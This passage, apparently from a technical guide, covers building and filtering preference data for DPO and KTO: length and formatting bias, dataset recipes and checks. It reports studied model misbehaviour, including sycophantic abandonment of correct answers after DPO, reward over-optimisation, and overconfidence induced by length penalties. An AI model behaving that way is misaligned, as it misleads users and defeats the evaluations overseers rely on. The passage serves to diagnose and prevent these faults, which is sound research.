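For ordinary chat and multi-turn conversations, Olmo 3's developers kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. Before this filtering, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the pairs labelled by a GPT judge. It was at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the pairs that took the chosen answer from a large model and the rejected one from a small model.

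According to *Olmo 3*, length control made the model's answers much shorter and lowered its scores after DPO, particularly on the mathematics benchmarks AIME and MATH. The developers accepted the loss because they almost always preferred the shorter answers in informal tests. During reinforcement learning, the length-controlled model improved more steadily and ended up better than a model trained without length control that had scored higher after DPO. The developers suggest that this happened with the 7-billion-parameter model because its answers had to fit into 8,000 tokens during reinforcement learning, and a more concise model could use that space better. If so, the benefit may be smaller with a higher token limit. The result also means that a benchmark score straight after DPO is a poor basis for choosing a length limit if more training will follow.

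Limiting the length difference between the chosen and rejected answers reduces the bias toward longer answers but doesn't remove it. In the example with eight candidates, keeping only pairs within 100 tokens of each other would cut the chosen answer's average extra length from 57 tokens to 9. It would also discard half the pairs, and the chosen answer would still be longer in 57% of the rest. To remove the remaining bias, a pipeline can sample from those pairs so that the chosen answer is longer in half of the sample. A fixed token limit is also loose for short answers and strict for long ones. Limiting the ratio of the lengths instead avoids this problem.

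Matching lengths can fail if another preferred trait is correlated with length. The study of spoken style first balanced lengths across the whole dataset, which didn't help. It then kept only pairs whose two answers differed by at most 30 characters, but the trained model's answers were still far too short, at 121 or 170 characters (the paper gives both figures). Colloquial language tends to be brief, so the model learned brevity along with the style. Adding a fine-tuning term for the chosen answers, with a weight of 0.1, brought the length back to 213 characters and kept the style. A weight of 0.3 restored more of the length but lost the style. The experiment was small, so these weights may not suit other datasets.

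### Correcting the score or the loss

A pipeline can also subtract a length penalty from the scores before choosing pairs. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) reports that this shortened answers by only 1% in iterative DPO. R-DPO, which adds a length term to the DPO loss, shortened them by 6%.

R-DPO had a much stronger effect on MultiPref, where it removed 77% to 89% of the length that DPO had added. But it overcorrected, and the policy then favoured the shorter answer on held-out pairs. SamPO, which compares equal numbers of tokens from the two answers, made the outputs even longer than DPO did. *BA-DPO* proposes a loss that estimates the size of the bias during training. At 8 billion parameters, a judge scored this method's answers 6.1 and ordinary DPO's 6.5. The judge's scores rose with length across all the methods, so the lower score may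 not mean worse answers.

Length corrections can also shift the problem to another trait. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted a penalty from the reward model's score for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times.

| | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
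| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Training without the length penalty had left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Expressions of doubt make answers longer, and reward models tend to score them lower, so leaving them out probably improved the score in both ways. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a team that measured only that and length would have considered the correction a success. The penalty was large and the method wasn't DPO, so the size of the effect may differ for preference pairs. But a length penalty applied before pairing would also favour answers without expressions of doubt.

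Lamparth and colleagues then re-tested a published correction that fits a curve to the relationship between score and length and subtracts it. Over all answers to the AlpacaEval prompts, the average magnitude of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But within prompts, the correlation became negative for all four of the strongest reward models, and for three of them it was larger in magnitude than before the correction. DPO pairs are chosen by comparing answers to the same prompt, so the correction would have favoured short answers even though the overall correlation was close to zero. Any length correction for DPO data should therefore be fitted and checked within prompts.

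### Over-optimising the scorer

Over-optimisation means that a model's scores keep rising while its true quality falls. It can happen when a trait helps up to a point but the scorer rewards it without limit. Suppose quality and length vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The scorer adds a point for every standard deviation of extra length, but an answer's true value falls by half the square of its length's distance from the average. The next table compares the top-scoring answer with a random one.

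| Candidates | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in score | 0.80 | 1.46 | 2.01 | 2.50 | 3.31 | 3.88 |
| Gain in true value | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

The decline starts somewhere between 8 and 16 candidates and doesn't show in the score. DPO can also push the policy beyond the best answers in its data, so a pool of eight may be unsafe even if its chosen answers look good.

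How soon this happens depends on the scorer. When Xiao and colleagues took the highest-scoring of 400 answers as the chosen one, they saw no clear harm, so their reward model was still picking useful answers at that pool size. To check another scorer, a team can take the scorer's top answer from pools of increasing size and have people or an unrelated scorer compare these answers, since the top scores will rise whether or not the answers improve.

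### Formatting as a sign of who wrote the answer

Formatting is easy to learn because it appears in every part of an answer. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, training a model to prefer three bold headings over two was enough to make it write answers with 81 headings. A scorer that gives higher scores to bold text or lists creates such a preference, and so does taking the two answers in a pair from different models.

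Curci and colleagues examined pairs in which the larger of two models always wrote the chosen answer. In the original judge-ranked data, the chosen answer was longer in 55% of pairs, with a median difference of 64 characters. With answers from Gemma 2's 27- and 9-billion-parameter models, the chosen answer was longer in 87% of pairs, with a median difference of 723 characters. With OLMo 2's 7- and 1-billion-parameter models, the median difference was zero.

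Although the chosen and rejected answers in the OLMo 2 data had equal lengths, other differences could still reveal which was which. For one OLMo 2 model pair, a classifier that used only 11 formatting features, such as bold text and numbered lists, scored 83% at telling chosen from rejected answers to mathematics problems, where chance is 50%. During DPO on data from single pairs of models, the policy's accuracy at ranking the training pairs was also about 27 percentage points higher than with the judge-ranked data, but it did worse on benchmarks. The policy had apparently learned to recognise which model wrote each answer.

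An average over the whole dataset can hide such a signal. Suppose bullet points appear in 70% of chosen and 40% of rejected answers to mathematics questions, with the rates reversed for chat. If the two groups are the same size, bullet points are equally common in chosen and rejected answers overall. But within each group, their presence or absence identifies the chosen answer 65% of the time, and a model can easily distinguish mathematics from chat.

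Using more generators weakens the signal because no single generator always appears in the same column. The next table shows the average percentage-point gain over seven benchmarks for four trained models.

| Source of the answers | Qwen2-1.5B | Gemma2-2B | Qwen1.5-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair of models (average over five pairs) | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Seven models | 0.79 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
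| Nine models | 1.45 | 2.00 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Original pool, ranked by a judge | 3.18 | 3.83 | 2.64 | 0.52 |

The gains from using nine models were mostly on IFEval, where three of the four trained models improved by 6 to 9 points. Curci and colleagues had used IFEval as one of three benchmarks to rank the nine models, so the chosen answers came from models that were good at this task, which may explain part of the improvement. On GSM8K, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 3.1 points lower.

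### Giving up correct answers under pressure

A policy can also learn a trait that none of the training examples shows. Blank, Ying and colleagues studied how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*). They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. After the answer, the user replied with one of 11 objections, such as "Are you sure?" or "I think you are wrong. Correct yourself." The sycophancy rate is the share of replies in which the model switched to a wrong answer.

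Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model had a rate of 12.5% after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after reinforcement learning. About half of its DPO data came from a judge's choices among answers from 23 models. Nearly all the rest paired chosen answers from Qwen3-32B with rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B. Training on the judged half alone gave a rate of 21.1%, and training on the Qwen half alone gave 38.1% (35% in the paper's main text).

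To find the cause, Blank and colleagues generated new answers to the same prompts and trained 15 models on data from different pairs of generators. The table shows nine of the results as percentages, with each generator's own sycophancy rate in brackets. The starting model's rate was 12.5%.

| Chosen answers from | Rejected answers from | Rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6) | 38.1 |
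| Qwen3-4B (6.7) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6) | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3) | Qwen3-4B (6.7) | 24.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (44.9) | Llama-3.2-1B (24.2) | 22.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1) | 17.9 |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4) | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7) | Qwen3-14B (5.3) | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (24.2) | Llama-3.1-8B (44.9) | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6) | Qwen3-32B (13.6) | 0.6 |

The ratio between the two generators' sycophancy rates matters more than the rate of the chosen answers' generator alone. That rate doesn't predict the result by itself, since Llama-3.1-8B gave in far more often than Qwen3-32B but produced a less sycophantic model. If $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates for the generators of the chosen and rejected answers, $\ln(s_C/s_R)$ is 3.1 for the first row and 0.6 for the Llama pair. Across the trained models, this log-ratio explained 76% of the variance in the final rate.

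The log-ratio fits the earlier formula for fully trained DPO, in which an answer gains weight according to how much more common it is among chosen answers than rejected ones. The policy can also go beyond both generators, as in the first row.

The larger generator was usually also the more sycophantic one, which makes it hard to separate the effect of sycophancy from that of size. In the OLMo 2 rows, the smaller model gave in more often and preferring its answers raised the rate, which supports the sycophancy explanation. But in the two rows with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, preferring the larger model's answers doubled the rate even though that model was slightly less sycophantic. Some other difference between large and small models probably contributes.

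Reversing the labels of the original Qwen data lowered the rate to 0.6%, but it isn't a remedy because it also lowered the model's MMLU accuracy from 56% to 39%. Most of that drop came from answers that didn't name one of the options.

Other losses also have this problem. KTO on Olmo 3's full data gave a rate of 33.6%, and five other losses that contrast good answers with bad ones gave rates between 32% and 45%. The highest rate is unreliable because nearly half of that model's replies contained no readable option. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone gave a rate of 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's.

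The objections in these tests didn't suggest another answer. When the user named a specific wrong option, the model gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% after, so there was little room for an increase. The study covers only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and this kind of conversation.

### Why filtering single examples failed

Only 4% of Olmo 3's pairs were conversations with several turns, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 of them. Both answers in those 11 pairs complied with the user. Blank and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 rate every answer for agreement with the user's views, and it found agreement in 5.9% of chosen and 6.4% of rejected answers. When exactly one of the two answers accepted a false claim by the user, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time. Judged by their content, the pairs therefore taught the model not to agree with false claims.

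The researchers next looked for pairs with a hidden influence. They measured how DPO had changed the model's internal activations on the test questions, then ranked the training pairs by how closely the difference between their two answers matched that change. Removing the top 60,000 pairs barely reduced sycophancy. In earlier work, dropping 30,000 pairs chosen by the same method had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%. A second method picked the 25,000 pairs that best fitted an instruction to yield to social pressure. Training on them produced a sycophancy rate less than 3 points higher than training on 25,000 random pairs.

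The number of pairs mattered much more than which pairs were used. The table gives the rate after training on random samples from the Qwen half.

| Pairs | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate (%) | 12.5 | 14.3 | 17.9 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 33.0 |

Each pair seems to carry a tiny part of the signal, so a filter has nothing obvious to remove. By these figures, a pilot run with 10,000 pairs would have raised the rate by less than two points, which a team might well have ignored.

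Changing the models that generate the answers works better than filtering. The original data for Tülu 3, in which a judge chose among answers from many models, lowered that model's sycophancy rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When the researchers replaced those answers with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%. Blank and colleagues recommend taking chosen and rejected answers from models with similar sycophancy rates. Having a judge choose among answers from a large pool of models can approximate this.

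### When one model writes both answers

When the reference model writes every candidate, the ratio $s_C/s_R$ starts at 1, and only the scoring can create a consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers. This should prevent the kind of transfer seen with the Qwen pairs, but that is an inference, because Blank and colleagues didn't train a model on pairs from a single generator.

The protection disappears if a pipeline adds answers from elsewhere. Suppose one candidate per prompt comes from a stronger model, and it is the chosen answer in 60% of pairs and the rejected one in 5%. Picking the stronger model's answer by its style, and guessing at random when neither answer has that style, would then identify the chosen answer 77.5% of the time. Candidates sampled with different system prompts can cause the same problem.

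Even when the same generator writes all the responses, the scorer's preferences remain in the data, and two studies have tested how much the trained model picks them up. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had Qwen2.5-7B write five lists of numbers for each prompt. A second copy of the model acted as judge, with an instruction that it loved a certain animal. They scored each list by how much this instruction raised the probability the judge gave it, then paired the best list with the worst and trained the first model on the pairs with DPO. When asked multiple-choice questions about its favourite animal, the trained model chose cats 5.5 points more often than a control model, and 7.9 points less often when the labels were reversed. It chose lions 9.5 points more often, but the effect for pandas was weak. A second round strengthened the effect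 in some cases.

The number lists contained nothing about animals, so the labels must have carried the preference. But the scoring subtracted what the judge would have preferred without the instruction, which isolates the bias far more than normal scoring does. The effect was weaker in a preliminary test with judges that wrote out a verdict.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used the judge's full score and GRPO instead of DPO. They trained two small models on invented words or numbers in 46 valid set-ups, and the judge's animal preference transferred to the model in 17 of them. The effects were small. A typical one changed the relative probability of two animal names by about 7%, and the animals the model named mostly stayed the same. When the judge came from a different model family, they detected no transfer. They also used judges that favoured rude, harsh or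 persuasive answers, and some of these traits appeared in the trained model's answers.

Nobody could see the signals in these experiments by reading the text. A preference for length or lists should transfer more easily, because it is visible in the answers and affects the scores much more.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much judges favour models trained on data generated by related models, on a scale where zero means no favouritism. The average was 19.3% when the generator was derived from the judge, 8.9% when both belonged to the same series and 2.8% when they belonged to different series of one family. In a pool of answers from many models, such a judge would too often mark related models' answers as chosen. With a single generator, it can't favour one model over another, but it may still favour the answers most like its own. Such a judge is also a poor choice for evaluating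 the finished model.

A scorer from another model family therefore seems better for both the training data and the final test. Adding more judges helps only with preferences they don't share. On MultiPref, a method for handling disagreement between annotators changed neither the length of the answers nor the preference for longer ones. *BA-DPO* explains that a bias shared by every annotator doesn't show up as disagreement.

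### Measuring traits before and after training

Comparing the chosen and rejected answers is enough to find visible traits. For each type of prompt, a team can compute how often the chosen answer is longer, has more lists or expresses less doubt. With 1,000 pairs of one type, this share has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so a result of 55% is very unlikely to be chance. A simple classifier trained on formatting features can find combinations that single counts miss. For KTO data, the team can compare desirable and undesirable answers in the same way.

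This check would not have caught Olmo 3's sycophancy, because agreement was equally rare in both columns. Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general limit for corrected scorers. Even with perfect knowledge of true quality, no measurement on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a correction that works from one that shifts the bias to another trait, because the measurement doesn't show which answers the trained model will write. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift.

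They recommend using the corrected scorer to select answers or train a model, with two different starting models, and then measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the results. For DPO or KTO data, the same tests can be run on the reference model and the trained policy. The training run should use the full dataset, or several sample sizes, so that a slow increase like Olmo 3's shows up.

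## Filtering, sizing and checking the finished set

Most pipelines drop some pairs or labels before training. Each filter removes unreliable examples but also changes which prompts the model trains on.

### A complete recipe

In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) built DPO sets for two models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. They drew most of the prompts at random from their SFT data and added a set of safety prompts. For each prompt, they sampled four answers from the SFT model at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95, and each model trained on its own answers. As the judge, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, graded answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness or from 1 to 5 for safety. The two models being trained write out their reasoning first, so the developers told the judge to grade mainly the final answer and not to penalise short reasoning.

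They paired the best answer with the worst and kept a helpfulness pair only if the best score was above 6 and the gap between the two scores was at least 2. For safety pairs, the best score had to be above 3 and the gap at least 1. If several answers tied for the top score, they picked one at random. If several tied for the lowest score, they used up to two of them as rejected answers. The table shows the helpfulness rules applied to invented scores.

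| Scores of the four answers | Result |
|---|---|
| 9, 8, 8, 4 | One pair, 9 over 4 |
| 9, 9, 4, 4 | Two pairs, the same 9 over each 4 |
| 10, 10, 9, 9 | Dropped, the gap is only 1 |
| 6, 4, 3, 2 | Dropped, the best score is too low |

The minimum top score keeps bad answers out of the chosen column and removes prompts that are too hard for the model. The minimum gap guards against label flips and mostly removes easy prompts, where all four answers are good. The remaining prompts are ones the model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly.

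The developers also dropped pairs in which one final answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. This limits length bias, but it removes prompts where the worse answer is bad because it leaves too much out. It can also discard a prompt that has another usable pair. Suppose the answers score 9, 8, 5 and 4 and have 600, 400, 380 and 350 tokens. The best answer is 1.7 times as long as the worst, so the prompt is lost, even though the answers that scored 8 and 4 would have passed every filter as a pair.

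The safety limits allow pairs in which both answers are safe. Safe answers score 3, 4 or 5 on the judge's safety scale, depending on other qualities, so a pair that scores 5 and 4 passes the filter. Razin and colleagues found that training on pairs of two refusals could make a model refuse less often, so it would be safer to require the rejected answer to score 1 or 2.

After these filters, 154,561 pairs remained for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger one. The developers trained for two epochs with beta at 0.5, which took about 1,200 steps for the smaller model. They evaluated only the finished models, so each filter's contribution is unknown.

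Other recipes use similar filters. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) requires a gap of at least 0.5 and removes near-duplicates, which it detects by shared word sequences. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) drops malformed answers, ties, and pairs that differ in length by more than 100 words.

### Weak chosen answers

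A fixed minimum score works with a judge's grades but not with most reward models, whose scores aren't comparable between prompts. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) instead compares each chosen answer with the policy's current output. At the start of every epoch, the policy writes one new answer to each prompt. If a reward model scores the new answer above the stored chosen answer, the method drops the pair for the rest of training.

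They argue that a bad answer in the chosen column does more harm than a good one in the rejected column. A model that learns to avoid one good answer can still write many others, but making a bad answer more likely takes probability away from all the good ones. Filtering improved results in their experiments, which used small models (up to 2.8 billion parameters). One experiment mixed answers from an existing dataset with answers from the SFT model itself.

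When the pairs come from a model's own samples, this filter at first drops them mostly by chance. If the chosen answer is the best of $n$ candidates and the new answer comes from the same model with the same settings, the new answer scores highest with probability $1/(n+1)$, which is 20% for four candidates and 11% for eight. The filter becomes more useful in later epochs because it then drops pairs whose chosen answers the improved policy can beat.

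A weak chosen answer isn't always a reason to drop a pair, as the experiments with pairs from small models showed. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on training models to read text from images, argues that a pair with a wide gap between the chosen and rejected answers can be useful even if the chosen one is imperfect.

### Pairs that other scorers dispute

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. They trained Llama3-8B with DPO on four existing datasets, then scored its answers with a reward model they had not used for cleaning. The table shows the average scores for two ways of finding bad labels, one using GPT-4o's grades and the other using a majority vote of six reward models.

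| Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, drop the pair | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, reverse the label | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Majority vote, drop the pair | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, reverse the label | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Dropping disputed pairs worked better than reversing their labels in every case. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the vote had rejected and 50 that it had kept. Many of the rejected pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Neither answer to such a prompt is likely to be good, so reversing the label doesn't help.

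Some of the gains may come from SFT rather than better preference training. Yeh and Li also used the chosen answers from each cleaned dataset for SFT, so the cleaning affected how good the model was before DPO began. Cleaning can't have that effect in a pipeline that samples from a finished SFT model. KTO benefited less from the vote. Its scores rose on three datasets, by at most 0.36, and fell by 0.46 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

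Yeh and Li recommend removing 20% to 30% of the data, but their results support this only loosely. On UltraFeedback, dropping the pairs with the smallest reward gap lowered the average score at every share they tried, from 10% to 40%. Pairs made from the best and worst of a model's own samples should also contain fewer flipped labels than these datasets. A pipeline can use a vote among reward models to set how many pairs to drop. Scoring the two answers in each pair with a few more reward models takes little compute compared with sampling.

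### Selecting by gap or difficulty

Some studies keep only a small part of the data. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, select the pairs with the widest gaps according to two measures. One is a reward model's score gap. The other is the difference in implicit reward under a 3-billion-parameter model that they had first trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. They convert each gap to a probability that the label is right, then combine the two:

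$$P = \frac{p_1\,p_2}{p_1\,p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

Combining probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 gives 0.97, while combining 0.9 and 0.2 gives only 0.69. If either probability is zero, the result is also zero, so a low enough score on either measure can rule out a pair.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on 6,000 pairs, about a tenth of the data, from two versions of UltraFeedback. One version had the original answers, and the other had the best and worst of five answers from the model itself. The table gives length-controlled win rates in percent.

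| Pairs used | Original answers | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| 6,000 at random | 22.7 | 31.5 |
| 6,000 with the widest reward-model gap | 26.3 | 35.1 |
| 6,000 with the widest implicit-reward gap | 29.7 | 33.7 |
| 6,000 by both measures | 30.0 | 36.4 |
| All | 28.6 | 32.3 |

On pairs built from the model's own answers, selecting by both measures was 4.9 points better than taking the same number at random. Part of this gain may come from a better scorer, because the reward model that Deng and colleagues used for selection was much stronger than the small, older model that had ranked the candidates. But selection also helped in three rounds of iterative DPO, where keeping 5,000 of 20,000 pairs per round raised the final win rate from 44.5% to 48.5%.

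*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes the most difficult pairs. It trains models on one half of the data and measures the DPO loss on the other half, so a pair counts as difficult if a model that wasn't trained on it prefers the rejected response. On a dataset of about 7,000 pairs, the best share to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% didn't help, which suggests that many of these pairs were too hard for the model rather than mislabelled.

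In contrast, *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends the pairs with the smallest implicit-reward gaps, because these pairs produce the largest gradients. It reports that training on 10% of the pairs matched training on the full dataset. Deng and colleagues tested pairs with implicit gaps near zero and found them slightly worse than random pairs on all three datasets they tried. Pairs with the widest implicit gaps beat random pairs on two of the datasets, but on summaries of Reddit posts their win rate was 30.8%, compared with 46.5% for random pairs and 83.3% for pairs that both measures favoured.

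Pairs that moderately match a validation set may be better for training than those that match it most or least closely. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, measured how closely each pair's gradient matched the average gradient from a separate validation set. They split the pairs into thirds by this measure and continued training two small models on each third. The third with the poorest match made the models worse at ranking new pairs, the third with the closest match led to overfitting, and the middle third worked best. A pair that helped one model could harm another, so a ready-made selection may not suit a new model.

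Nearly all of this evidence comes from datasets with answers from other models or people. For a model's own samples, the safest approach is to drop pairs with a small score gap and pairs that a second scorer ranks in the opposite order. Choosing the pairs with the closest scores is risky because scorers most often misrank them.

### How many pairs to keep

A model's own answers can be highly redundant. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, training on 6,000 random pairs gave about nine-tenths of the improvement from the full set. With beta lowered to 0.01, 3,000 selected pairs did about as well as the full set.

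An even smaller set can work for KTO. *Less Data, Better Alignment* selected 1,871 examples from 54,236 answers by Mistral-7B, using score cut-offs and a limit on disagreement between three evaluators. The table compares the results of training on this set and on others, averaged over four runs.

| KTO data | Examples | MT-Bench | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 7.41 | 52.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 20,000 | 7.25 | 54.0 |
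| Own answers, at random | 1,871 | 7.10 | 52.8 |
| Score cut-offs only | 1,871 | 7.20 | 53.3 |
| Cut-offs and agreement | 1,871 | 7.50 | 57.3 |

The selection clearly mattered, since the random set of the same size made the model worse on MT-Bench. It is less clear why the agreement limit helped. Without it, 4,297 examples passed, so the limit removed more than half. But the limit was a variance of 2.5, and three scores between 7 and 10 have a variance of at most 3, so it should have removed very few. The two sets may have differed in some other way. The gains were also smaller for a Llama model, which didn't improve on MT-Bench.

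The final set is small, but building it took about 116 judge calls per example. Each of the 54,236 answers needed three gradings and a check for errors.

If the number of epochs stays the same, a larger set also means more training steps, so a set can look too large when the model has just trained for too long. Olmo 3's developers found that both set size and stopping point need tuning. A team can train on nested subsets, such as 5,000 pairs, 20,000 pairs and the full set, and evaluate several checkpoints from each run. Unwanted traits may also grow with the number of pairs, as sycophancy did with Olmo 3's data.

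Several pairs per prompt make a set look more varied than it is. *OffSeeker* pairs each of the two best attempts at a task with each of the two worst, so its 21,000 pairs contain only about half as many different attempts as 21,000 pairs with no attempts in common. Reusing answers makes sense when sampling takes a lot of compute, as with long research tasks. Otherwise, new prompts are likely to add more.

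### Topics and test questions

Filters change the mix of topics because they remove some kinds of prompt more than others. Suppose a pipeline starts with 10,000 chat prompts and 10,000 mathematics prompts, and its filters keep 60% of the chat prompts and 20% of the mathematics prompts. The finished set is then 75% chat.

In LLM-jp-4's set for the smaller model, one mathematics source has 5,000 pairs with low reasoning effort but only 874 with high effort. Longer reasoning may have made more of the four answers to each prompt correct, so fewer prompts had a large enough gap between the answers' scores. Many sources contribute exactly 2,500 or 5,000 pairs, which suggests that the developers capped the larger ones. A team can restore the balance by capping topics with many pairs and sampling more prompts for those with few.

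An unbalanced set may weaken some abilities without lowering the average score. The model in *Less Data, Better Alignment* improved overall on MT-Bench, but its mathematics score fell from 6.45 to 5.70. The paper suggests that the prompts included little mathematics and that the evaluator for conciseness penalised long derivations.

Variety within topics can help too. Yeh and Li tagged prompts by subject and kept 6,000 whose tags added something new. This raised the average score on three of their four datasets and lowered it slightly on UltraFeedback.

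The training prompts must not include test questions. When the LLM-jp-4 developers used a dataset for both training and evaluation, they trained only on its training portion. But datasets often contain material copied from other datasets, so it is also worth searching the training prompts for the text of every test question, including translations.

### Checking the set and the trained model

| Check | Warning sign | Likely fault |
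|---|---|---|
| Blind human sample | People often prefer the rejected answer | Scorer errors, or swapped columns |
| Distribution of score gaps | Many pairs just above the minimum, or a few huge gaps | Near-ties, or broken answers |
| Length and style | The chosen answers differ consistently within one type of prompt | Scorer bias |
| Share of prompts lost | One topic loses far more than the others | A filter that removes hard or easy prompts |
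| Chosen and rejected log-probabilities | Both fall steeply | Likelihood displacement, or too much training |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | It stalls while training accuracy rises | Memorised pairs |
| An unrelated scorer | It finds no gain where the original scorer does | Over-optimised scorer |
| Shuffled labels | The control run improves as much as the real one | The gain doesn't come from the preferences |

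**Before training.** For the human sample, raters should see the two answers in random order, without scores or labels, and be able to say that neither is better. Raters also make mistakes, so their disagreement with the labels overstates the flip rate. If raters err at rate $h$, independently of the scorer, and disagree with the labels at rate $d$, the flip rate is

$$e = \frac{d-h}{1-2h}$$

Two raters who each err 10% of the time disagree with each other on 18% of pairs. If each rater disagrees with the labels on 14% of pairs, about 5% of the labels are flipped. With 200 pairs and one rating each, the standard error of this estimate is about 3 points, so it can distinguish 5% from 20% but not from 8%. Raters should also read some of the pairs with the narrowest and widest gaps, and some that the filters removed.

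The share of prompts lost is most informative when measured after each filter and for each topic. If the length limit removes half of the coding prompts, for example, it is probably too strict for code.

During training, the loss can keep falling while the chosen answer becomes less likely, so a team should track the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers separately. A steep fall in both is a reason to read the model's new outputs, though it doesn't prove that the model has been damaged.

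The loss can fall even when labels are wrong. Deng and colleagues found that it fell as quickly on pairs whose labels the scores most strongly contradicted as on pairs whose labels they most strongly supported. A model trained on UltraFeedback pairs whose labels contradicted the reward model's scores won 25.8% of its comparisons, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on random pairs.

The held-out pairs should come from prompts that don't appear in the training set, because pairs from the same prompt can share an answer. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the least useful third of their data, the training loss fell, but the average implicit-reward gap on test pairs dropped below zero. When they trained on the third that led to overfitting, the average gap kept growing even as the test loss rose, because a few pairs had very large gaps. Accuracy and loss are therefore worth tracking as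 well as the average gap.

Very high held-out accuracy can also be a bad sign. If people estimate that 5% of the labels are flipped, a policy that learned only true quality would agree with about 95% of them. Accuracy of 99% would mean it also predicts the scorer's mistakes, perhaps from length or formatting.

After training, a scorer that helped build the data tends to overstate the gain. In Oh and colleagues' tests with a weak reward model, win rates judged by that model often exceeded 90%, while accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10%. The final test should therefore include a scorer from a different model family and some benchmarks with fixed answers. LLM-jp-4's developers evaluated their models with GPT-5.4, a different judge from the one used to build the data, but both judges come from OpenAI and may share preferences.

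For the control run, a team swaps the chosen and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs and trains with the same settings. If $m$ is the difference in implicit reward, the average loss on a pair is then

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-m)$$

This is lowest at $m = 0$, where the policy starts, so one pass through the data should change the model very little. For KTO, the team can shuffle the labels among the answers to each prompt, which keeps the share of desirable answers the same. If the control still improves, the cause may be noise in the evaluation or an effect of training that doesn't depend on the labels. This control would have been useful for Lee and colleagues' mathematics results, because their model improved even when it was trained to prefer wrong answers over right ones.

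A second control trains on a random subset the same size as the filtered set, which shows whether filtering works better than random selection. Both comparisons need repeated runs. In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, MT-Bench scores from runs that differed only in random seed had standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.11, about the same as the 0.09-point gain over the untrained model.
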